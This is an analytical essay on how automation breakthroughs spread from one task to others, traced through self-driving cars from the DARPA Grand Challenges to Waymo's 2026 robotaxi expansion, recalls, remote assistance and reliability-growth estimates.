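# How fast breakthroughs in robotics and automation spread from one task to others

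## The question, and three ways a breakthrough can spread

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, and robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines to sense and move in the physical world. Machines may fail at a task for decades until one team builds one that can do it. A breakthrough is the first such success, under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because crossing an empty desert doesn't show that a car can drive through a town. After a breakthrough, everyone else has to decide what it implies for the many tasks that machines still fail at. Well-informed people have both overestimated and underestimated how far and how fast breakthroughs spread.

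One often-retold misjudgment concerns driving. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked which kinds of work computers take over. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. Driving a car through city traffic was one of their first examples of a nonroutine task. Their table of predictions listed truck driving alongside janitorial work, as manual labor that computers had little opportunity to replace or assist.

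Levy and Murnane returned to the example a year later in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). Naughton's blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes their description of a driver turning left, who faces "a wall of images and sounds" from oncoming cars, traffic lights, storefronts, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to judge the size, position and likely danger of each. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce this behavior. They concluded that computers "cannot easily substitute for humans" in jobs like truck driving, in a sentence that MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines* reprints.

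In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entry covered less than eight miles of the 142-mile route. Five vehicles finished the 2005 race. In October 2010 Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and over 140,000 miles with a little help from someone in the driver's seat. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT emphasized this reversal in their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*. In the excerpt that accompanies WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), they wrote that the challenge of automatic driving on populated roads "has largely been met". They also took the car as a sign that abilities were passing from science fiction into everyday life within a few years, and that the results would reach virtually every task,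 job and industry.

The retelling is a little unfair to Levy and Murnane. They wrote that the programming was enormously difficult "at present", exempted highly structured situations, and noted in their first chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks, as software under development that had so far played little part in computerization. None of them had a way to tell how soon computers would be able to drive. The desert race also didn't test Levy and Murnane's example of turning across oncoming traffic, since the route ran through unpopulated country and had no such traffic. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, puts driving first in a list of tasks that economists wrongly thought safe from automation, and dates the first driverless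 cars to two years after the 2003 paper. In a footnote he concedes that those early cars had a low level of autonomy, and thanks Levy for the point.

### Why driving looked out of reach

The economists chose this example because drivers cannot fully explain how they drive. To program a computer in the ordinary way, someone must first understand every step of a task and write the steps down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his illustrations was the driver, whose skill cannot be replaced by schooling in the theory of the motorcar. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. People can break an egg on the edge of a bowl, or recognize a bird from a glimpse, without being able to state the rules they follow, so a programmer has no rules to write down. In *The Glass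 Cage*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr applies the same idea to the left turn. The driver's brain estimates times and distances and coordinates arms and legs, yet a driver who tried to document the turn would produce only generalities.

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the related observation that it is easier to get machines to perform at an adult level on checkers or intelligence tests than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Autor's explanation is that people invented arithmetic and logic as formal procedures, which are easy to turn into code, whereas the abilities to see and move evolved without anyone having to write down how they work.

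Autor saw two ways around the obstacle. One is environmental control, which means simplifying the surroundings until a machine with little flexibility can cope. Robots fit windshields to new cars on an assembly line, but repair firms send a technician to replace a broken one, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame took more adaptability than any robot had in 2014. In warehouses that used the system of Kiva, a company Amazon bought in 2012, motorized carts carried whole shelves across a level floor to human workers, who handled all the goods. Autor and colleagues credit the idea to the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who noted in 1960 that control of the environment can substitute for flexibility. Ordinary cars also depend on environmental control, since they need smooth surfaces. Roads, parking lots and the like cover about 43,000 square miles of the lower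 48 states, roughly the area of Ohio. Driverless cars can use these existing surfaces, but a kitchen robot has nothing comparable already in place.

The other way is machine learning, in which engineers give a machine many examples and let it infer the rules. Real systems can combine the two, and Autor counted Google's car among the least recognized cases of environmental control. The choice affects how easily a success spreads to other places and tasks. A car that relies on detailed maps needs them for every new town. A machine that has learned from examples may work in a place nobody has prepared, but probably only to the extent that the place resembles those examples, and a new task usually requires new examples.

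Susskind disputes Autor's description of learning machines as recovering the rules that people tacitly apply. He argues that many such machines find rules of their own. His best example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that experts traditionally considered awful. AlphaGo had studied 30 million moves by human experts, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned instead from three days of play against itself. If Susskind is right, people's inability to explain a skill is a poor guide to which task will be automated next. He proposes asking instead whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine can follow some routine for it, human-like or not. This seems correct as a description, but it does not help much with forecasting, because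 until someone can name the features that make a task routinisable, the surest sign is that a machine has already done it.

### Pace and ability

The driving example, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee use it, combines two questions. The first is whether, if driving went from failure to success in a few years, we should expect other tasks to do so as quickly. The second is whether whatever made the cars work also helps a machine pick fruit or fold a shirt. The answers can differ. Two tasks can be automated in the same year because both benefited from cheaper chips, even if progress on one didn't help the other. A technique can also carry over from one task to another but need twenty years of work before it succeeds there.

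Their own argument is mostly about pace. They start from 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis made information technology a category of business investment, and assume that computing power doubles every 18 months, which gives thirty-two doublings by 2006. They compare this to an old story in which each square of a chessboard holds twice as many grains of rice as the one before. Thirty-two doublings mark the start of the second half of the board, where the quantities become absurdly large. On this reading, the driverless car, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson and commercial machine translation were the first products of the second half.

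The weak step in this argument is the inference from more computing power to better performance on tasks. In the same chapter, Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the computer scientist Martin Grötschel, who found that computers became 43 million times faster at a standard optimization problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. Anyone working on another task can buy the faster processors, but the better algorithms were specific to that kind of problem, and algorithms for other tasks won't necessarily improve as much.

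They also call computers a general purpose technology. Economists use this term for an innovation, such as steam power or electricity, that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention in those industries more productive. This is a good reason to expect some kind of spread, but it is no basis for predicting how fast the spread will be.

The measured pace also depends on the starting date. Success in 2005 came only a year after the failure of 2004, but Carr points out that engineers had been building robotic cars since at least the 1980s. Measured from then, progress in automated driving was slow. People can also overestimate the pace. Levy and Murnane recall that in 1964, when a computer could already play good chess, it was easy to assume that machines would soon be able to cross a crowded room and choose an apple from a bowl. Forty years later, that problem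 was still unsolved.

### What can carry over

Ability can carry over in three ways, and they leave very different amounts of work for the second task.

Skill transfer occurs when a trained system does better at a second task because of what it learned on the first. Suppose a driving network has learned to recognize cyclists in San Francisco, and engineers then train it further on footage from Phoenix. If it makes fewer errors in Phoenix than a network trained only on the Phoenix footage, skill has transferred. Without that comparison, the engineers couldn't tell whether the San Francisco training helped or cyclists are just easy to recognize in Phoenix.

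Method transfer occurs when engineers reuse a technique on a second task but collect new data and build a new system. For example, a company might take the combination of laser scanner, radar, cameras and maps from cars to heavy trucks. The sensors sit higher on a truck, and a truck takes longer to stop, so the company has to record new data and tune and test the system again.

Input transfer occurs when a second task benefits from cheaper sensors, computing, money or trained people that the first one produced. In driving, the clearest example is people. Chris Urmson, like many others, came into the field through the DARPA races, according to an article from the Rockefeller Foundation, and Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team beat Urmson's in 2005, later started Google's self-driving program. Data can also transfer, as when Google's cars used the huge amount of road data that the company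 had collected for Google Maps and Street View. Lower prices can help other tasks too. The laser unit on the roof of Google's car cost eighty thousand dollars when Carr was writing, and a cheaper one would help any machine that has to measure distances.

People who say a breakthrough is "spreading" seldom specify which of these they mean, though the three have different consequences. Where skill transfers, the second task needs less training data, sometimes perhaps very little. Where only the method transfers, the second task still needs a whole development project. Cheaper inputs lower the cost of trying, but the attempt may still fail. The evidence also differs. A controlled comparison can establish skill transfer, while evidence of the other two comes from engineers' designs, price lists and the careers of the people involved.

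### Three dates and the lags between them

Claims about speed are most likely to go wrong when they compare a laboratory video of one machine with the sales figures of another. Recording three dates for each task can avoid this: the first convincing demonstration, the first regular service without a human operator on site (though someone may watch or help remotely), and wide use. A lag is the time between two of these dates, or between the same date in two tasks, such as the first demonstrations of a driverless car and a driverless truck.

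Each date also needs a note of exactly what the machine does. Autor and colleagues warned against assuming that a computer must reproduce everything a worker does. Cash machines, for example, took over much of the bank teller's job without verifying signatures or making conversation. Similarly, a truck that drives itself only on freeways has taken over part of a trucker's job, so its dates apply only to that part.

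Google's early cars show why a successful demonstration can be far from a usable service. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin laid out ten hundred-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, and a trip didn't count if the driver touched the wheel or brakes even once. The team took a year and a half to complete all ten, according to a *New Yorker* article by Burkhard Bilger that *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes at length. The cars still had to handle other cities and bad weather. By the time of Bilger's article, they had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident, about twice the distance an average American driver goes before crashing, but always with a person ready to take over. Thrun estimated that without that person, the car could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways, which are easier than other roads, before making a major mistake. That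 is a fifth of the average driver's distance between crashes, though not every major mistake ends in a crash.

The shortfall is in reliability, meaning how long, or over how many attempts, a system works before it fails or needs help. Low reliability explains much of the delay between a demonstration and a service. A service then reaches wide use through diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms, places and industries. Costs and laws can matter as much as engineering at this stage. Carr, for example, expected that uncertainty over who pays when a driverless car injures someone would delay sales.

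Much of the disagreement over driving comes from which of these dates each side used. Brynjolfsson and McAfee judged by a remarkable demonstration. Levy and Murnane had written about replacing people in driving jobs, which requires at least a service. Their claim about truck drivers was still true on public roads when *Race Against the Machine* came out.

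## From the desert race of 2004 to driverless taxis

DARPA announced its Grand Challenge in 2003, hoping to attract people from outside the usual defense contractors. Fulton and Pransky (2004), in *DARPA Grand Challenge*, trace it to a military mandate that a third of American ground combat vehicles should run without crews by 2015. More than 100 teams applied, and on March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles set off from Barstow, California, toward Primm, Nevada. They had ten hours to cover 142 miles of desert trail for a $1 million prize. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, did best but got stuck after 7.4 miles. Fulton and Pransky report that observers regarded even this as a technological breakthrough, though no vehicle had completed the course.

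DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on October 8, 2005, over a different route of 132 miles. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge* page, five teams completed it, though some accounts count only four because the fifth vehicle took longer than the ten hours allowed. Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen called Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour. Sandstorm came second, and all but one of the 23 finalists went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004.

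The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. DARPA turned a former air force base in Victorville, California, into a mock city and put 11 robots in it, along with about three dozen cars driven by people. The robots had to cover 60 miles in about six hours while obeying California's traffic rules. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reports that five robots were out of the race within three hours. One, a 12-ton truck, had nearly hit a building, and another had waited too long at the entrance to a traffic circle. Cornell's and MIT's cars collided, without damage, when one pulled out as the other was passing it. Six robots finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. The race was much closer to Levy and Murnane's left turn than the desert had been, but the mock city had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights. The consensus afterwards was that fully autonomous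 consumer cars were probably at least a decade away.

### What changed between 2004 and 2005

Thrun, who led the Stanford team, explained Stanley's design in his 2010 article *Toward Robotic Cars*. The car had five laser range finders on its roof, which swept beams across the scene and measured the distance to whatever reflected them. Stanley's software combined these readings into a three-dimensional cloud of points and searched it for anything that rose vertically from the ground. On a rough trail the car pitches and bounces, so two readings of the same flat ground can look like a step. The software therefore calculated the probability of an obstacle, given the possible errors in its estimate of the car's position and tilt, and marked a spot as blocked only when that probability passed a threshold.

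The lasers reached only about 26 meters. At 40 miles an hour a car covers that distance in a second and a half, too little time to stop on dirt. A camera sees much farther, but the color and texture of a desert road change from mile to mile, so no fixed description of "road" would have worked for the whole route. Stanford used the lasers to train the camera. The software learned the color and texture of the ground just ahead that the lasers showed to be clear, then looked for similar ground in the rest of the image. It did this ten times a second, which extended the car's view to as much as 200 meters. Because the lasers supplied the examples, nobody had to label any pictures.

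Stanley also had to estimate its position. It combined data from satellite navigation, wheel rotation and motion sensors in a Kalman filter, a standard method of weighting measurements by how reliable each one is. The estimate could still be off by a meter or more, enough to put a wheel over the edge of a mountain road. Stanley corrected the sideways error by lining up the center of the road on DARPA's map with the center of the clear corridor in its laser readings. In 2007 Stanford's next car, Junior, reduced the error to a few centimeters by matching lane markings to the map.

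These techniques explain Stanley's win better than they explain why five vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles had no self-training camera, yet they finished within about twenty minutes of Stanley. Sandstorm is the clearest example. The same Humvee failed at mile 7 in one race and completed the next with the same builders and broadly the same approach, after another year and a half of testing and repair.

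Most of the technology was also older than the races. DARPA's own Autonomous Land Vehicle carried a laser scanner in the 1980s. In Munich, the engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his group fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and in 1987 it drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at about 60 miles an hour. Computers of the time were far too slow to analyze whole images, so Dickmanns had them examine only small windows where the lane markings should appear, and used a Kalman filter to predict where to place those windows. In 1995 the group's sedan drove roughly 1,000 miles between Munich and Denmark in ordinary traffic, with the computers in control for about 95% of the way. Its longest stretch without human help was 98 miles (158 kilometers). In the same year a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, while its passengers worked the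 gas and brakes.

### A breakthrough or a threshold?

Judging vehicles by whether they finish a race can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a vehicle fails at random, on average once every *m* miles. Its chance of covering 132 miles is *e* to the power −132/*m*, which is about two in a million if *m* is 10 miles and 27% if *m* is 100 miles. A team that steadily improved its vehicle tenfold over several years would see only failures for most of that time, then soon have a good chance of finishing.

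The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the vehicles improved. Five finishers out of 23 correspond to about 87 miles between failures. For 2004, a best distance of 7.4 miles among 15 starters suggests about 2 miles between failures. This is a fortyfold gain, or a little over five doublings, in 19 months. The comparison is imperfect because the routes differed and failures are not really random. The 2004 teams had also had only about a year to build their vehicles, so many of the early failures were probably basic faults that were quick to fix. Still, the vehicles became far more reliable in a short time, so the position of the finish line alone doesn't explain the change in results.

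The 2005 race was a breakthrough by the strict definition, since no machine had covered such a course before. But it did not require the kind of new ability that the reversal of opinion about driving seemed to imply. Machines had followed roads for almost twenty years, and Dickmanns's sedan had driven most of the distance of the 2005 race on a motorway without help. In 2005 machines covered the distance off-road, with no person in the vehicle to intervene. Anyone who had tracked miles between failures since the 1980s would have been less surprised by this than someone who asked only whether a machine could drive, and would also have seen how much work remained before a car could carry the public.

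### From test cars to a taxi service

Thrun began leading Google's project in January 2009, with several other veterans of the races on his team. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and in November 2017 Waymo said it was driving on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It began charging for rides there a year later, at first with employees at the wheel. In October 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win, it opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area.

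General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first company to run a regular service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco, according to the roboticist Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. GM suspended the service and shut it down at the end of 2024, and Waymo has led the American market since.

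Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas at the end of 2026, though sources disagree about the total. On September 1, 2026, when Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, the blogger Herger (2026) gave 13 in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* and 15 in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave 14. The difference between 13 and 14 is probably San Antonio, where Waymo had launched early in the year and then paused. Herger's higher figure was about two weeks premature, since Cadena 3's *Waymo lanza su servicio de robotaxi en Las Vegas* counts Las Vegas, which opened in mid-September, as the fifteenth market. Waymo later resumed service in San Antonio, and its *From the road* (2026) announced on October 14 that anyone there could hail a car. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*,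 also found 15 areas on the company's map in late October.

Waymo's latest reported total is more than 500,000 paid trips a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Most of these trips are in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data to put the number there at about 357,000 a week in September 2026, a record but only 8% above the previous peak in April. The best count of Waymo's vehicles is 4,488, from a safety recall that had to cover every car (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

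Competitors are growing too. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Chinese companies, including Baidu, also run large services.

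Driverless cars are not yet widely used. The United States has about 260 million cars, or one Waymo for every 58,000. The business also loses money. Hong reports that Waymo's division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also includes several smaller ventures, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Driverless cars had their first convincing demonstrations in the desert in 2005 and in traffic in 2007. Regular service began in 2020, and it is still unclear when they will be widely used.

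### Rare situations

In his 2010 article *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun wrote that the main elements of autonomous driving were in place, but that cars still had to handle new roads, moved lanes and construction zones, none of which the DARPA races had tested. He added that sensors, computers and software all had to become "orders of magnitude more reliable". An ordinary driver meets a particular unusual situation perhaps once in several years, but there are a great many such situations, and a fleet that drives millions of miles will meet most of them.

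Construction zones were still causing problems sixteen years later. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* gives the details from Waymo's recall filing. Between October 1 and November 6, 2026, eight Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that cones, patrol cars or work vehicles had closed, and some could have kept driving at speed. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on November 6, but three more entered a coned-off work area on November 9. Nobody was hurt. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country while it worked on a fix.

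A task may be easiest to demonstrate in one place and easiest to offer as a service in another. Thrun had expected self-driving to begin on highways, which he called by far the easiest environment for it, but Waymo started on city streets and didn't offer the public freeway rides until late 2025. Freeways have fewer kinds of events per mile, but a mistake at 65 miles an hour is much more dangerous, and a stopped car is itself a hazard there.

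The second recall shows that a small gap in the software can cause a crash. In May 2026 a police officer was directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped at the officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off before the officer had released it and hit another vehicle. The software could recognize the signal but didn't keep applying it while the officer was out of view. Tests of gesture recognition alone could easily have missed this fault.

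Repairs don't always work the first time either. In late 2025 Waymo changed its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to the federal road safety regulator happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The regulator reopened the question in November 2026. Waymo replied that it had made large improvements and had received no citations since March.

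### Proving that the car is safe

Even a company with a safe car needs time to show that it is safe, because fatal crashes are rare. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, at a rate of *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no death in *n* miles would be *e* to the power −*rn*. To have 95% confidence that the cars are no worse, that chance must fall to 5%, which happens when *rn* is about 3. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculates that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over twelve years to drive that far. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

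Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Because deaths are rare, the company had to put thousands of cars into service before anyone could compare death rates directly, and regulators had to allow those cars on the road on weaker evidence. Part of that evidence came from injuries, which are much more common. By the company's figures, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths combined, the reduction was 95%. The difference was larger still at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404.

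These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they cover five areas where it chose to operate. The company also keeps changing the software, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The difference is still so large that it is hard to believe the current cars are worse than human drivers on those streets. It is weaker evidence about how they perform on freeways, in floods or in cities that Waymo hasn't entered.

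### People at a distance

Waymo's cars have no driver on board, but people help them from a remote center. When the software cannot determine a safe action, it sends a request to the center, where someone looks at the camera images and suggests what the car should do. This help let the company begin service before its software could handle every situation. People disagree about whether cars that depend on it should be called driverless.

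Brooks says the taxis are not driverless, at least in the original sense, which excluded both a driver on board and a remote driver giving control inputs. His main evidence is the power cut in San Francisco on Saturday, December 20, 2025. Drivers there must treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's software followed the same rule but occasionally asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service and told the fleet to pull over. Waymo said it had added the check out of caution when its fleet was small, and that new software would let the cars proceed more decisively. To Brooks, this looked like removing a safety feature because there weren't enough people to support it.

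Brooks adds that the remote center is only part of the hidden labor. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open, and other workers tow stranded cars. The company has also trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. A taxi driver does most of these small jobs without anyone noticing. Brooks expects that how often people have to intervene will determine whether the business can make a profit.

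The best reply is that the cars seldom need help. Hubbard's figures for California show 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, while Waymo drove 33.3 million miles. That is one stop every 206 miles, about four for every hundred rides, or an average of 73 an hour. If each stop took five minutes of someone's time, which is a guess and probably a high one, about six people would be busy at any moment for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. The actual staff must be larger to cover busy hours, and the count may omit questions that someone answers while the car keeps moving. Even so, Waymo would need far fewer people than one hidden driver per car.

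Brooks is right that the service depends on people, and the averages don't resolve his point about emergencies, because a power cut or an earthquake affects every car in a city at once. If a quarter of those 7,000 crossings had produced a request, San Francisco alone would have generated as many requests in one day as all of California did on an average day in the summer of 2026. These data also show little sign that the need for people is shrinking. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and the third quarter, so the work grew in proportion to the miles driven.

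The driverless taxi service of 2020 counts as the first regular one even though its cars had remote help. No company has reported a car that never needs such help, which would be a further achievement.

### How long reliability takes

If reliability doubles at a steady pace, the time needed to reach a target is

time needed = log₂(required reliability ÷ present reliability) × doubling time.

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Improving from Waymo's one assisted stop every 206 miles to one every 206,000 miles, a thousandfold gain, would take just under ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply the distance by 1,024. That would take 16.6 years at 20 months per doubling, a pace estimated for driving, or 5.8 years at 7 months per doubling, a pace measured for AI on computer-based tasks.

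| Improvement needed | Doublings | At 20 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 11.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 16.6 years | 5.8 years |

By this calculation, remote help let Waymo open without waiting for those ten doublings. Errors in the doubling time matter most in such a forecast. Setting the required reliability too low by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only one doubling time, while using a doubling time of 7 months when the true figure is 20 makes the predicted wait too short by a factor of almost three, even if the other numbers are right.

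Google's self-driving car provides a rough check on the 20-month doubling time. By Thrun's estimate, the car around 2013 needed to go five times as far between major mistakes to match the distance the average driver goes between crashes. That takes 2.3 doublings, or 3.9 years, which leads to 2017, the year Waymo first took the person out of the driver's seat. The agreement is partly luck, since Thrun's figure was for freeways and the 2017 cars drove on suburban streets.

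The 20-month estimate also calls for caution, because it rests on a driver-assistance system, whose human driver is supposed to catch its mistakes. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls the attempt to develop such a system into a driverless one a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in saying so, since it competes with Tesla, which has taken this route. But the worry is reasonable, because a count of how often drivers take over is little evidence of how a car would cope when nobody can take over.

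A steady doubling time also depends on engineers continuing to find failures to fix, and each doubling makes the remaining failures rarer. A company must drive about ten million miles to observe ten failures of a kind that happens once in a million miles, and then drive a similar distance to check the repair. Google's test cars took years to cover half a million miles, but Waymo's fleet now drives about 50 million miles each quarter, or ten million in less than three weeks.

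## From one city to the next, and from cars to trucks

A breakthrough should spread most easily from one city to another, because the task, the vehicle and the company stay the same. Waymo's expansion is the best test of this. The table gives the dates of three steps in six of Waymo's areas, mostly from the company's own announcements.

| Area | Tests with an employee at the wheel | First trips with nobody at the wheel | First public driverless service | Months from driverless trips to public service |
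|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | 2009 (Bay Area) | March 2022 | August 2023 | 17 |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | early 2023 | March 2024 | about 12 |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 |
| Miami | 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2 |
| Dallas | 2025 | late 2025 | February 2026 | about 3 |

The intervals have clearly shrunk. The starting dates are the least certain, because Waymo sometimes visits a city, leaves and comes back. Steve Mahan rode alone in a prototype in Austin in 2015, so one could also put the lag there at almost ten years. But by the time Waymo resumed testing in Austin in 2023, it had replaced that prototype and most of its software.

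Waymo usually admits invited riders before it opens a city to everyone, and the wait between the two has also become shorter. It lasted eight months in Los Angeles and a little over five in Dallas, which opened to everyone on August 4, 2026. In San Diego and Tampa, it lasted six weeks. Waymo has also begun to open cities in batches. Its first simultaneous launch was in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). Ten of its 15 areas opened in 2026.

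Some of this acceleration has little to do with how well the technology transfers. In Phoenix, Waymo was still working out how to run any driverless service, so those 35 months measure invention more than spread. In San Francisco, it had to wait for a state commission to approve paid rides. Waymo also chooses where to expand, and seven of the 15 areas are in Texas and Florida, where state law stops cities from setting their own rules for driverless cars.

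The new services also start small. *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (KERA News, 2026) reports that Houston's began with dozens of cars covering about 25 square miles. According to Bloomberg figures for September, cited in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars covering 330 square miles, while Denver, San Diego and Tampa each had a few dozen cars covering 50 or 60 square miles. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix together had about two-thirds of the fleet. Waymo can now start service in a new city quickly, but it hasn't yet shown that it can quickly expand a new service to San Francisco's scale.

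### What carries over and what Waymo repeats

Waymo's cars share their driving software, so a lesson from one city can reach all the others. A spokesman told Houston's public radio station that the company applies what the sensors pick up "broadly throughout our fleet". Faults spread the same way. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the company then recalled about 3,800 cars, because any of them could have entered a flooded road. In May it also paused service in Atlanta while it updated the software, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

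Waymo's launch in Dallas probably relied on driving skills transferred from other cities, since the company would have struggled to open there within months if its cars had needed to learn most of their driving locally. A direct test would compare Waymo's system with one trained only in Dallas, but the company has no commercial reason to build one.

Waymo repeats a good deal of work in each city. It maps the streets in detail using manually driven cars, tests with an employee at the wheel, and then carries its own staff in driverless cars before opening the service to the public. It also needs depots and people to clean, charge and repair the cars. In Dallas, it gave this work to the rental company Avis (CBS News, *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*, 2026). Orlando's mayor said the city had worked with Waymo for several months before the launch.

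Even within a city, one approval doesn't cover every road. More than five months after opening in Dallas, Waymo was still testing driverless cars at the terminals of Love Field airport. It was about to start driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the last step before offering those routes to riders.

Waymo has been fairly careful about changing the city and the vehicle at the same time. Its newer minivan, the Ojai, has different sensors and computers from the older Jaguars. Waymo released the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026). Two weeks later it opened service in Denver and San Diego using only Ojais (RTTNews, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026).

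The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% below that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. A few dozen cars in a new city will take much longer to drive enough miles for such a comparison. Until then, riders and regulators there have to rely largely on results from elsewhere.

### Snow, freeways and other countries

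Snow hides lane markings and curbs, changes the shapes that a car compares with its map, scatters laser light and makes the road slippery. Waymo began winter tests in Michigan in 2017, but Denver is its first market with heavy snow every year. Public service there began in September 2026, so its first winter has only just started.

In November 2025 Waymo announced that it would begin driving its cars by hand in Tampa, New Orleans and Minneapolis. Tampa had public riders less than ten months later, but the other two cities still had no public service at the start of December 2026. Snow may be part of the reason in Minneapolis, but not in New Orleans.

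Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It had tested its cars on California freeways since at least August 2024 and began carrying passengers on them in November 2025, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips* (2026). In April and May 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and seven in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software may have either failed to recognize the zone or been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

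The second cause helps explain why more than five years of public service on city streets hadn't prepared the cars for freeways. A car that is unsure what to do can usually stop on a slow street, but on a freeway the software must keep choosing between hazards, and it sometimes chose the coned-off lane.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, changed the software, and tested it in simulation and on the road. The cars returned to freeways in Phoenix on July 29, about ten weeks later, and then in other cities. By the autumn they were again driving into closed lanes, and on November 6 one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their cruisers.

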